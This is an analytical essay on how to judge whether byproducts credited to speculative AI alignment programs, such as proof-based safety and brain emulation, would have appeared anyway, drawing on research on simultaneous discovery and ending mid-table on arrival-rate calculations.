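# Would It Have Happened Anyway? Judging the Byproducts Credited to Speculative AI Alignment Programs

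## What the question is and how to state it

An alignment moonshot is a research program that aims at a large, unlikely advance in making advanced AI safe. Some try to surround powerful AI systems with mathematical proofs about what the systems can do. Others try to copy a brain into a computer, or look for a theory of what an intelligent agent is. The people who run these programs often concede that the main goal may be out of reach, and many add that the work will be worthwhile anyway because of its byproducts. A byproduct, or spillover, is a tool, result or dataset from a program that is useful even if the program doesn't reach its main goal. This defence is hard to judge because other people also write proof software, map brains and prove theorems, and some of them would have produced the same thing for their own reasons.

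The defence usually takes the form "even if the program fails, it will have given us X". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in favour of the proof-based approach, makes this defence: "Even short of full-scale solutions, they stand to produce significant societal value". Its leading example is safer critical infrastructure. Anyone who offers this as a reason to fund a program is claiming both that X is worth having and that X needed the program. If X would have appeared in the same year anyway, a failed program added nothing by producing it.

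These two assertions call for different evidence. Users, buyers and citations can show that a tool is useful. Showing that it needed the program means estimating what would have happened without the program, based on what other groups were doing and planning. The essay illustrates how easily the two are confused. To show that proof-based methods are becoming practical, it cites a US defence program that used formal proofs to remove exploitable bugs, and AI theorem provers whose success rate on a standard benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year. These examples are decent evidence of feasibility, but they are also evidence that other people were already advancing the same technology.

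IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from a US think tank, openly argues for both usefulness and need. It asks Congress for $150 million over five years to publish complete wiring diagrams of five small-mammal brains. It says the work has "reverberations far beyond" AI safety, including in psychiatric drug discovery and energy-efficient chips. It also says that companies will not pay for a map that anyone can use for free, and that academic laboratories cannot assign dozens of engineers to one five-year goal without conflicting with tenure clocks and grant cycles. An outsider can check claims like these. The proposal's two authors know the field and have a stake in the answer, since one co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up research organizations of the type the proposal recommends, and the other runs E11 Bio, one of those organizations.

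There is some tension between saying that a byproduct is valuable and saying that it needed an alignment program, because the more it is worth to people outside the field, the more reason they have to make it themselves. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses similar reasoning about feasibility. It points out that a proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox, or that a drone cannot crash, would have "tremendous financial and practical value" even without new worries about AI, and argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, examples would come to mind at once.

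A defender has two decent replies. The first, which IFP makes, is that some valuable things have no buyer because nobody can charge for them. The second is that the technology has only just become feasible, so the lack of past examples proves little. I think the second reply is weaker than it looks as an argument that the moonshot is needed, because whatever made the technology feasible for the moonshot probably made it feasible for everyone else too.

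### Three kinds of program

**Mathematically guaranteed AI.** Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to check a powerful AI system's outputs before they reach the world. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its outputs, and a safety specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that an output meets the specification, perhaps with a bound on the probability of failure. Much of this work relies on proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which are software that checks proofs about mathematics and programs step by step. The largest example here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA, which by its own rules looks for capabilities "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

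The aims of such a program can change. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's thesis as of May 2026, says the original 2024 version was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified gatekeepers. The new version concentrates on open tools for modelling and verification, and on uses such as cybersecurity. Better proof tools would have been a byproduct under the 2024 goal but are close to the main goal now, so an assessor has to say which version of the program they are using when they call something a byproduct.

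*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computer model built to reproduce both the biological parts of a brain and how they interact, in as much physical detail as the modeller chooses. Building one requires recordings of brain activity, a reconstruction of the wiring, and a digital model that fits both. The wiring is studied in connectomics, which maps a brain's neurons and the connections between them.

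Alignment researchers want these things for different reasons. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, discusses a plan to run human minds on computers before 2040, so that trustworthy researchers could work faster than biology allows. Its participants estimate that imaging one human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion in total. Other researchers want to know how brains produce social motives, in the hope of building something similar into AI. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list eight ways neuroscience might help and say that many of the proposals are still at an early stage.

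Doubts about the main goal are easy to find. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case weak and judges that investing before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that concern about AI was the original reason for working on emulation, but is now "less certain" of that reasoning because AI is moving so fast. Schons also lists other, "potentially even greater" benefits, such as digital experiments for mental health research, which is an early form of the "even if" defence.

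**Mathematical theories of agents and learning.** Researchers in this area, part of which is called agent foundations, try to state precisely what it means for an agent to reason, choose and learn well when it is part of the world it reasons about, has limited computing power, and may face other agents that can predict it. They draw on logic, game theory, decision theory and the theory of machine learning. The byproducts are theorems and definitions, such as a rule for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logicians and theoretical computer scientists may value these results even if they don't care about AI safety. The programs also draw on one another's work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that its approach does not attempt to solve agent foundations, but it suggests infra-Bayesian probability, a theory of uncertainty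 from this mathematical work, as one way to build cautious world models.

### Useful, credited, additional

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred, or would have occurred later or in a different form, without the program. Estimating it requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the program. Most baselines include independent drivers, meaning funders, teams, markets or communities that would have pursued the byproduct for their own reasons. In brain mapping, the US National Institutes of Health is an obvious candidate because, as IFP notes, Congress gave it several years of funding for its share of the BRAIN Initiative, a federal neuroscience effort.

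People often confuse additionality with attribution, which is the question of who did the work. Author lists and software histories answer that question fairly well, but they don't show what would have happened without the program. A program can be credited with a tool that three other groups were about to release. It can also be decisive for work credited to others. Ammann expects the most consequential applications of Safeguarded AI to come from researchers and companies who build on its tools after the program ends. If that happens, the program could have high additionality even if it gets little formal credit.

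Usefulness is also a separate question, and a byproduct can be harmful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the field's output may do more damage than good, though it allows that connectomics could be an exception. A harmful byproduct that nobody else would have made is fully additional, which counts against the program.

Chapter 15 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the clearest statement of why the baseline matters. It opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of something important and didn't do it. Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available sooner, so it is worth only "the value of having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been". The blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) quotes this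 argument at length. Proving a theorem that someone else would have proved next year probably does the world little good, however brilliant the proof. Bostrom allows that even a slightly earlier answer can be immensely valuable, mostly when people use it at once or when it supports further work that is important and urgent.

On this view, the central quantity is the delay, meaning how much later the byproduct would have appeared in the baseline. The delay depends on the arrival rate, which is the chance per year that someone else produces the byproduct, given that nobody has yet. If that chance stays constant, the average delay is one divided by it. Bostrom also compares the value of the earlier arrival with what the same talented person could have done by working on something else, a comparison that defenders of byproducts tend to leave out. The loss of work that the program's money or people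 would otherwise have supported is called crowding out. If a program hires the best three people in proof automation, its losses include what those three would have written elsewhere.

A footnote in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* describes an awkward case. Two groups of mathematicians, Linusson and Wästlund in one and Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma in the other, announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. The conjecture concerns the expected minimum cost of an assignment when costs are random. Suppose the two efforts were independent, a second proof adds nothing to the first, and without either group the proof would have taken another ten years. (The post calls the second assumption plainly false and the third pure speculation.) Then each paper is worth nothing on Bostrom's measure, because the other would have established the result at the same time, even though together they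 brought it forward by ten years.

Bostrom's measure, applied to one group at a time, gives that group's counterfactual contribution, which is the value with the group minus the value there would have been without it. These contributions need not add up to the total. Shapley values do add up to the total. A contributor's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could join. If Linusson and Wästlund join first, they add ten years and the other group adds none. If they join second, the figures swap, so each group's Shapley value is five years. Someone deciding whether to fund one more group should look at the counterfactual contribution, which is zero here, though the Shapley value might be preferable for dividing a prize between the two.

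### Four choices that fix a claim

The claim "the program gave us better verification tools" is too vague to be true or false. Four things have to be settled before anyone can estimate how much later those tools would have arrived without the program.

Whether a byproduct would have happened anyway depends on how specifically it is described. It can be described as a kind of tool, a particular tool, or one feature of that tool. With enough detail, every byproduct is unique and no one else would have made it, so a defender can always reach full additionality by adding detail. A broad enough description has the opposite effect, because almost everything would then have happened anyway.

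Connectomics is a real case in which the answer changes twice as the byproduct is described more narrowly. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, wants wiring diagrams of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the brain computes its innate drives. He says that nearly all of the best neuroscientists with a knack for AI work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum instead. If he is right, "maps of brain wiring" has strong independent drivers while "maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem" has few. Maps of just the hypothalamus circuits that control hunger do have independent drivers, since Byrnes notes that obesity research has made data on those circuits abundant.

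The baseline can leave out a single grant, the whole program, the people, or the founding idea. Without one grant, the program may pay for the work from its next budget. Without the program, some of its people would go on building the same thing at a university. If the idea is gone too, there may be nothing for anyone to build. A reader commenting on the *Superintelligence* post makes a related point about mathematics. In that reader's view, the discovery that finally mattered was often the posing of an interesting question, and the theorem that answered it was already available.

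It can be hard to tell what counts as "the program." Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* presents one brain-mapping technology, PRISM, under four aims: cheaper mapping of mammalian brains, molecular information in the maps, therapies and brain–computer interfaces, and brain simulation. AI safety appears under the last aim. The organization has four supporters, including the Hearst Foundations and Eric and Wendy Schmidt. An assessor could ask what would have happened if E11 Bio had not existed, or if it had lacked only the money given for the sake of AI safety. That money might be very little, and the assessor would have to ask the funders how much it was.

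How much a delay matters depends on how long the byproduct stays useful. A five-year delay is serious if the byproduct is useful for six years but trivial if it is useful for a century. The same reader's comment gives the example of Google's early search ranking, which relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then roughly ninety years old. A fifty-year delay in proving the theorem would not have affected Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. For theorems with no present use, the relevant period may be very long, which makes most delays look small.

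Some views about AI, however, favor a short window. Someone who expects decisive developments within five years will treat a result that would otherwise arrive in year six as if it would never have arrived. Short and long windows are both coherent choices, but a defender has to use the same one throughout. It makes little sense to use a five-year window to show that the byproduct needed the program, and then a fifty-year window to add up its benefits to medicine.

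**Whether a substitute counts.** The baseline usually contains a substitute rather than an exact copy, such as a commercial product with a licence fee, a slower method, or a smaller dataset. IFP argues that private firms cannot profit from a public map, so its argument depends on the map being open. A pharmaceutical company's private map of the same circuits would help its own chemists but nobody in an AI laboratory, so whether it counts depends on which users one has in mind.

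Neural tracer studies are a partial substitute for a full connectome, so an assessor who gives them no weight will overstate what the connectome adds. These studies follow a few connections at a time, and Byrnes describes them as the artisanal, small-scale version of connectomics. He has read probably hundreds of them and found them extremely useful.

Once these four things are settled, the claim can be stated in a form that people can dispute: without X, the world would have had neither a byproduct fitting description Y nor any of the substitutes Z for N years of period T.

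### One invented tool, several answers

Suppose a proof-based alignment program pays six people to write Plumbline, an open-source add-on for a proof assistant. An engineer gives it the control software for a city's water pumps, and it tries to prove that the pressure in the pipes stays below a limit. Unusually, it can prove an upper bound on the chance of a burst pipe even when the engineer can give only a range for how likely a disturbance is.

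Suppose also that we know the baseline exactly, though no real assessor could. Without the program, a company would have released a closed tool for the same job, without the unusual feature, one year after Plumbline's release. A university group would have released an open one after three years, also without the feature, and somebody would have added the feature to the open tool after eight years. If the program had existed but this grant had fallen through, the program would have found the money six months later. If the six people had never joined, the program's other staff would have needed two more years.

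Let D be the delay and T the period over which the byproduct matters, and assume for simplicity that it is equally valuable in every year of that period. The additional share of its value is then D/T, or 100% if D exceeds T.

| Byproduct claimed | Removed in the baseline | Substitutes that count | Period | Delay | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unusual feature | Whole program | Open tools only | 5 years | 8 years | 100% |
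| The unusual feature | Whole program | Open tools only | 10 years | 8 years | 80% |
| A tool for this job | Whole program | Open tools only | 5 years | 3 years | 60% |
| A tool for this job | Whole program | Open tools only | 10 years | 3 years | 30% |
| Plumbline | The six people | Same tool by other staff | 10 years | 2 years | 20% |
| A tool for this job | Whole program | Open or closed tools | 10 years | 1 year | 10% |
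| Plumbline | One grant | Same tool, later grant | 10 years | 6 months | 5% |

Every row describes the same history, and an honest person could defend any of them. Substitutes can also be counted in part. If the company's closed tool is worth half as much to users as an open one, then over ten years the program saves them one year with no tool and two years with a tool of half the value. Together these are worth two full years out of ten, or 20%, which falls between the 30% and 10% in the table.

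A benefit can be small even when a high share of it is additional. Suppose any tool for this job saves water companies 100 units of money a year, and the unusual feature saves them another 3. The feature is fully additional over five years, which is worth 15 units. The tool itself is only 10% additional over ten years if closed tools count, but that is worth 100 units.

It is a mistake to combine the usefulness in one row with the additionality in another. A fundraiser who takes the yearly saving from the tool and "nobody else would have done it" from the feature will claim 103 units a year for ten years, or 1,030. If the closed tool counts as a full substitute, the correct figure is 100 for the year in which no tool would have existed plus 24 for the eight years without the feature, which makes 124, or about an eighth of the claim. Anyone who hears a moonshot defended by its byproducts can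 check for this mistake by asking for the usefulness and the additionality of the same thing, described in the same words.

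## Finding out whether others were already working towards it

Suppose the claim is that, without the program, nobody would have released an open tool of this kind for at least three years. To test it, an assessor has to look for people who might have released one. It makes sense to begin with work older than the program, then check for rival teams, other funders, users who needed such a tool and could pay for it, and finally the inputs that went into the byproduct. This order runs roughly from least to most effort, and strong evidence found early can make the later checks unnecessary.

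### Where to look

The easiest check is to look for anything that fits the byproduct's description and predates the program's first grant. Papers, theses, talks and patents are dated, and public code repositories record when each change was made. If a working version already existed, the program can be credited at most with improving it. A prototype is harder to interpret. If its makers were still working on it in the year before the program began, they would probably have finished it anyway. If they had dropped it three years earlier, that is mild evidence in the program's favour, because the idea was available but somebody had tried it and given up. Often the earlier work belongs to the program's own founder, who would presumably have carried on in some form, so the question becomes how much the money sped that person up. Finding no earlier work is weaker evidence than it seems, since people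 in a neighbouring field may have had the same idea under another name.

For rival teams, the useful evidence is when each one started, had a working result and made it public. Publication dates alone can mislead. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies races to work out the shapes of proteins, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists upload a finished structure at about the time they submit the paper. The archive keeps the structure secret until publication, so the upload dates show what each team had finished before it could learn of the other's result. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine uploaded its finished structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden on 3 April. The archive released Irvine's structure in June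 and Leiden's in August. The release dates put Irvine two months ahead, but it had finished only a week before Leiden, which had started first.

The gap between two public results can also be a bad estimate of the delay, because teams that learn of a rival's success tend to change their plans. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten after collecting their data but before uploading a protein structure took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams beaten after uploading. The slower teams tended to add more structures to the paper and more analysis of what the protein does. If a rival tool comes out two years after the program's, an assessor should therefore ask the rival team what it was planning on the day the program's tool appeared. The gap can also understate the delay. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein conclude that competition makes scientists rush, so a rival with nobody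 to race might have been slower.

The years just before a program is announced are more informative than the years after, when others may have dropped the problem because they heard that a well-funded team was working on it. Some records also come out late. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* notes, for example, that US patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months or more. It also reports that when the patent office began publishing applications at 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%, so public news of a project does seem to deter some duplicates.

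An assessor needs to know whether another funder would have paid the same people to do the same thing. The best evidence is what happened when the team applied elsewhere. If it turned down another offer because the moonshot's money arrived first, the program was almost certainly replaceable. Rejections from ordinary funders before the program stepped in suggest that it wasn't. If there is no record of other applications, an assessor can look for similar grants in the public databases of the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the European Union, and in the tax filings that list US private foundations' grants. A funder that paid similar amounts for similar work in the same year is a plausible replacement, but praise for the field is little or no evidence that a funder would have paid for the work. ARIA's rule that it looks for capabilities others are unlikely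 to achieve is evidence of the agency's intentions, so an assessor still has to check what other funders were planning.

The geneticist Barbara McClintock might well have struggled to fund her work through ordinary grants. In the 1940s she argued from experiments on maize that some genetic elements move around the genome, and most of her field dismissed the idea. She could carry on because the Carnegie Institution had created a permanent post for her that didn't depend on peer-reviewed grants.

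Even if another funder would have paid for the tool, the moonshot's money may still have made a difference. Suppose a public agency would have paid $2 million for the tool, but the moonshot paid instead. The agency then spends its $2 million on the next proposal on its list. In effect, the moonshot funded that proposal, which might be nearly as good as the tool or might be worthless. A defender who wants to credit the moonshot with that proposal has to identify it.

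Users with money and a need are easiest to find through what they already pay for. Companies with a problem hire people to handle it by hand, buy poor tools or put out tenders, so job adverts and procurement notices are good places to look. For instance, a firm that wants hospitals to use its AI on medical scans has to build extra models that catch odd or badly taken images, because its product fails without them. It will work on AI reliability whether or not it cares about alignment. A need like this makes it likely that someone would have built a substitute for the byproduct, though often a proprietary one. If there are no paying users, the assessor can rule out only commercial drivers, because academics and hobbyists might still have made the byproduct.

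The assessor checks the inputs last because this takes the most technical knowledge. They list what the byproduct needed, such as a method, a dataset, a code library or affordable computing, and note when each became available to outsiders. If the last input arrived only a few months before the byproduct, the lack of rivals means little, because others had hardly any time to use it. If every input had been available for decades, the lack of rivals is much stronger evidence that others were not about to produce the byproduct. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, for example, although physicians had used sound in diagnosis for millennia. By contrast, Einstein later judged that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Lorentz had already recognised the key equations and Poincaré had taken them further. If only the program had a certain input, such as unpublished data,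 that rules out most rivals, but the assessor then has to find out whether others were working towards that input.

A discovery and its main use can also need separate answers about whether others were already working towards them. Nobody else seems to have been close to finding green fluorescent protein, which came out of research on how jellyfish glow. But when cell biologists wanted a marker they could see under a microscope, several laboratories tried the protein at about the same time.

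### How often two teams find the same thing

An assessor who has found no rivals needs some idea of how common rivals are. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people make them independently. He called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings that remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made the same discoveries without access to his work.

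Lists like these show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that had a single discoverer. Critics also said the 1922 list was vague about when two ideas are the same. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, tried to do better by using citations. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to credit both by citing the two papers side by side, so he used an algorithm to search for pairs repeatedly cited this way, and it found 10,927. Some pairs are more alike than others, so he also published four measures of similarity for each pair: how often authors cite the two papers together, how similar the texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back (INSEAD Knowledge, *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*).

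Clancy compares Bikard's pairs with several other attempts to measure the rate, including Hagstrom's 1966 survey, Painter and colleagues' study of new vocabulary in evolutionary medicine, and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds's study of US patent disputes. The table adds the figures from the published version of Hill and Stein's protein study.

| Who looked | What counted as a match | Result | Main distortion |
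|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports that a rival has already published their current project | 1.2% of respondents, or about 2.5% over a whole project | Assumes that people are on average halfway through |
| Hill and Stein | Two teams finish the same or a very similar protein before either result is public | 5% of 67,297 projects | Catches only rivals who were very close to finishing |
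| Painter and colleagues | Several papers bring the same lasting technical word into the field in the same year | 197 of 3,488 words, or 5.6% | Counts one author who uses the word in two papers |
| Bikard | Later authors keep citing two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers | Misses papers with few citations |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | The patent office has to rule on who invented first | 1,329 rulings against 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02% | Counts only formal disputes |

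The highest rate in the table is more than two hundred times the lowest, mostly because the counting rules differ. Clancy settles on 2% to 3% as plausible for academic papers. Suppose a project takes a year and carries that risk of somebody else publishing it first. If the author drops it and the risk stays the same each year, Clancy calculates a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Clancy thinks it quite plausible that most papers, if erased from history, would still be missing two decades later.

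The protein data probably don't support a yearly risk that low. Hill and Stein put the chance of losing a race at 3%, but that covers only the time between submitting a paper and publishing it, and structures usually stay secret for just two to six months. If the risk is constant, it comes to between 6% and 17% a year, which leaves a 3% to 30% chance that nobody else gets there in twenty years. But proteins are an unusually easy case for rivals, because everyone can see the question and it has one right answer. Competition also varies widely across proteins, so a single rate fits none of them well.

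Important results attract more rivals. In the protein data, structures that two teams raced to finish received an average of 26 citations over five years, and the others received 17. Clancy suggests that others might have a 10% chance each year of finding an important idea, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years. He argues that others are less likely to make discoveries whose importance is clear only afterwards, because few people are trying to make them. A defender's case is therefore stronger if documents from the time show that hardly anyone else saw why the byproduct mattered.

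Experts are not very reliable judges of how close the competition was. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a scientist was to be scooped between submission and publication. The average guess was 27%, about nine times the rate in the data. Only 9% of those contacted replied, and people who worried more about being scooped may have been more likely to answer. Still, an assessor who relies on interviews should expect experts to exaggerate the competition somewhat.

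Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, come closer to Merton's view. They searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work instead of the old. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, though their test is loose, since two papers with quite different findings could displace the same old one. Merton's model assumes that the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Li, Lin and Wu found that the real distribution has a long tail, with a few discoveries that have very many discoverers. This is another reason not to apply an average rate to a particular byproduct.

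For theorems, the best evidence may come from the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy draws on work by Borjas and Doran, who quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis on a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and when contact improved, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. So even a large and talented community can miss results for decades. Clancy adds that the end of isolation doesn't seem to have changed the quality of American mathematics much, perhaps because the most important ideas had already spread between the two countries or because both sides had found them.

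### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In 2024, participants in an online discussion about AI alignment and science tried to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making. They reasoned that someone who wants to do research that wouldn't happen anyway should study people who have done it. The nominations included McClintock's moving genes, Wegener's theory of continental drift and Shannon's information theory, along with two that matter to alignment research, logical induction and singular learning theory.

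One participant pointed out a serious weakness in this method. It is hard to verify that nobody else was close to a discovery, because once it is public, anybody who was about to make it stops trying or never publishes. The clearest cases are discoveries that the world ignored for a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were neglected for decades until several scientists found them again, which shows that nobody had been right behind him. But Mendel may also have made little difference, since the laws took hold only when the others found them. So the best evidence that nobody else was close often comes with evidence that the discovery had little effect at the time.

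If a program's result went unread for several years and nobody else produced it in that time, that is evidence that nobody else was working towards it, though the result presumably brought little benefit in those years. If people took the result up within weeks, the lack of later rivals shows almost nothing, and the assessor has to look at what other researchers were doing before it came out.

The nominations were also unreliable, which matters for fundraising claims. One participant asked two AI chatbots for candidates and had to remove many, including the gene-editing method CRISPR, because several people had discovered them independently. People who have read only about the person who got the credit can easily believe that nobody else was working on the same thing.

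### What to expect before looking

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of it others would do anyway. Some argue that people outside the field will leave the highly theoretical work undone. A company that stops its language model from producing racist text keeps much of the benefit, so it has reason to do that work. A theorem about agents in general helps everyone equally, and may help only with systems that don't exist yet, so no company has much reason to pay for it.

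The other side points to the size of academia. One estimate from around 2020 started with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists thought to be working on AI. Its author guessed how much of their work made present systems safer, including capabilities work that did so by accident, and how much of that would carry over to far more powerful systems. The author also assumed that a unit of this work was worth 80% less than a unit aimed directly at the long-term problem. Even so, and without counting industry, the estimate put academia's contribution at about the same scale as the dedicated field's. The author put little trust in the exact figures, and after the criticism said they were wrong but still thought the argument was sound.

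Critics replied that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. One of them guessed that the dedicated field does about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a much larger discount than 80%. As a hypothetical example, if there were 300 dedicated researchers and 3,000 academics on neighbouring topics, an 80% discount would mean the academics contributed as much as 600 dedicated researchers, or two-thirds of the total. If the dedicated group did 70% of the work, the academics would contribute only as much as about 130, a discount of roughly 96%. Nobody in the exchange could measure the discount. One participant thought that not knowing about the danger from AI might make a researcher's work on a relevant topic 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%.

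This quarrel is mostly about the main goal of alignment research, and the argument from focus doesn't apply well to byproducts. One critic dismissed formal proof methods because nobody can yet write a precise specification for "doesn't manipulate us". That may be a good reason to doubt that academic work on proofs will solve alignment. But engineers can write specifications for a water pump or a web server, and people who have never thought about alignment can build good tools for proving that such systems meet them. Focus matters more where the program's own unusual question led to the byproduct, as with some theorems and definitions.

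Before looking at a case, it seems reasonable to expect low additionality for a tool that outside users want, and higher additionality for theory that only someone worried about advanced AI would have asked for. Both expectations are weak, and a named rival with a dated prototype should override them. Some cases fall in between, where a program's unusual question leads to a theorem that academics then find interesting for their own reasons. Their later interest is poor evidence that they would have asked the question themselves.

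### Drivers that are not really independent

A rival may depend on the program it seems to compete with. If so, the rival's work would not have happened without the program, and an assessor who treats it as independent will understate the program's additionality. Some people, for example, count general relativity as a near-simultaneous discovery because David Hilbert and Gunnar Nordström came close to it. Others reply that both men were following Einstein's work in progress, so without him they might not have been close at all.

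The error can be large. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, search for twin discoveries by finding papers that later researchers use in similar ways. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs*, they found 18,417 candidate pairs in a large collection of physics papers and checked 80 highly cited pairs by hand. They judged 64 of these to be simultaneous discoveries but only 34 of the 64 to be independent, so treating all 64 as independent would have nearly doubled the count. Kim and colleagues note that scientists often spread one discovery over several papers, which may explain part of the difference.

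When another group's work is connected to an alignment program, the link is usually a shared founder, funder or idea. Two organizations may look independent although the same person started both or the same donor funds both. Convergent Research, for example, incubated both the group that develops Lean and the brain-mapping organization E11 Bio. Ideas are harder to trace than money. A university group may have no financial tie to a program and still have taken up the problem because its leader attended the program's workshop. Acknowledgements, citations, workshop attendance lists and past employers can reveal such links, and it's worth asking the leader where the idea came from. The safest evidence of independence is work that a rival began before the program was public, provided the rival hadn't heard about it privately.

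A shared cause isn't always a problem. Bikard attributes twin ideas partly to people in distant places working at the same scientific frontier and seeing the world in similar ways. If two teams build similar proof tools because both have access to the same new language model, they still count as independent, as long as the model didn't come from the program. The test is whether the rival would still have had the people, money and idea if the program had not existed.

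Whether others were already working towards a byproduct also depends on what the assessor leaves out of the baseline. Suppose one donor supports a moonshot and a university laboratory that is building a similar tool. If the baseline leaves out only the moonshot, the laboratory still has its grant and counts as a rival. If it leaves out all of the donor's interest in AI safety, the laboratory probably drops out too. A fundraiser could be tempted to count the laboratory as the program's achievement when listing byproducts and as an outside competitor when arguing that the field is healthy.

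### The opposite mistake

Once a result exists, it is easy to think that somebody would have found it anyway. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton as claiming that singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", or discoveries that others would have made if the winner hadn't got there first. Merton's evidence included researchers' worries about priority, which suggest that they believe others are close behind. But the protein survey shows that they can believe this far more strongly than the facts warrant. Merton's claim is also almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can always say that the missing rivals gave up.

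Hindsight makes this worse because we already know which inputs mattered. Once we know about the stethoscope, we can see that a physician who listened to chests only needed a tube, but physicians had gone without one for a very long time. In the 1980s Piotr Wozniak, who later wrote the first widely used spaced repetition software, wanted to know how long to wait before reviewing something he had learned. He assumed that psychologists had measured the best interval long ago, but he found nothing in their books more accurate than his own results.

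The safest approach is to count as drivers only people the assessor can name, using documents they wrote before the byproduct appeared. A record that a particular group had a grant for the work, two staff and a prototype is evidence, while the claim that someone in academia would have done it is a guess. The assessor can also check how well the field's expectations held up. If a survey or roadmap from the year before the program listed ten tools that other groups were about to build, the number that existed five years later shows roughly how far to trust such plans. Plans slip and people change jobs, so the assessor should not assume that even a named rival would have succeeded.

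### A short checklist

1. Write down the byproduct, what the baseline leaves out and which substitutes count, before searching.
2. Look for anything older than the program that fits the description, and find out whether its makers were still active.
3. For each rival, record when work began, when it was finished and when the result became public. Ask what the rival changed after hearing of the program.
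4. Ask the team for its other funding applications and their outcomes. If another funder would have paid, find out what that funder bought instead.
5. Look for users who were already spending money on the problem, and ask whether they would have shared a solution.
6. Date the inputs and note which of them came from the program.
7. For every driver found, check for a shared founder, funder or idea, and discard those that would have vanished with the program.
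8. Discard any driver without a name or a document from before the byproduct appeared.
9. If nothing turns up, write down where the search went and who was asked, so that someone from a neighbouring field can see what it missed.

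## Estimating how much later it would have arrived

A search for rivals rarely shows when one of them would have produced the byproduct. An assessor is more likely to learn that one university group had a prototype, that a company had advertised two relevant jobs, and that nobody else seemed interested. The invented history of Plumbline supplied the exact delays, but in real cases the assessor has to estimate the expected delay in years from partial evidence like this.

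### The basic sum

Suppose a byproduct is worth v a year and stays useful for H years. In each of those years, the program adds v only if nobody else would have produced the byproduct by then, so its expected contribution for the year is v times the chance of that. The expected total is the sum over the H years. If the chance is 90% in the first year, 70% in the second and 50% in the third, and the byproduct is useless after that, the program is expected to add 2.1v out of a possible 3v, or 70%.

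Few assessors could defend a separate chance for every year, so it is simplest to start with a constant arrival rate, r. Cut each year into n short slices and suppose that, in any slice, somebody else produces the byproduct with chance r/n. The chance that nobody has produced it after t years is then (1 − r/n)^(nt), which gets closer and closer to e^(−rt) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. Adding up v × e^(−rt) over the whole period gives:

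additional value = v(1 − e^(−rH))/r

Dividing by vH, the byproduct's total value, gives the additional share, (1 − e^(−rH))/(rH).

Because the risk is continuous, the yearly rate isn't quite the same as the chance that a rival arrives within a year. A rate of 0.05 means a 4.9% chance, and a rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance. A rate can exceed 1, unlike a probability, and a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. A yearly chance p converts to a rate of r = −ln(1 − p).

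If v = 1 and H = 10, the byproduct is worth 10 units in total. With a rate of 0.5, the program adds 1.99 units, or about 20% of the total. With a rate of 0.05, it adds 7.87 units, or about 79%. The table gives the additional share for three rates and three periods, with units in brackets.

| Arrival rate | Average wait | Useful for 5 years | Useful for 10 years | Useful for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
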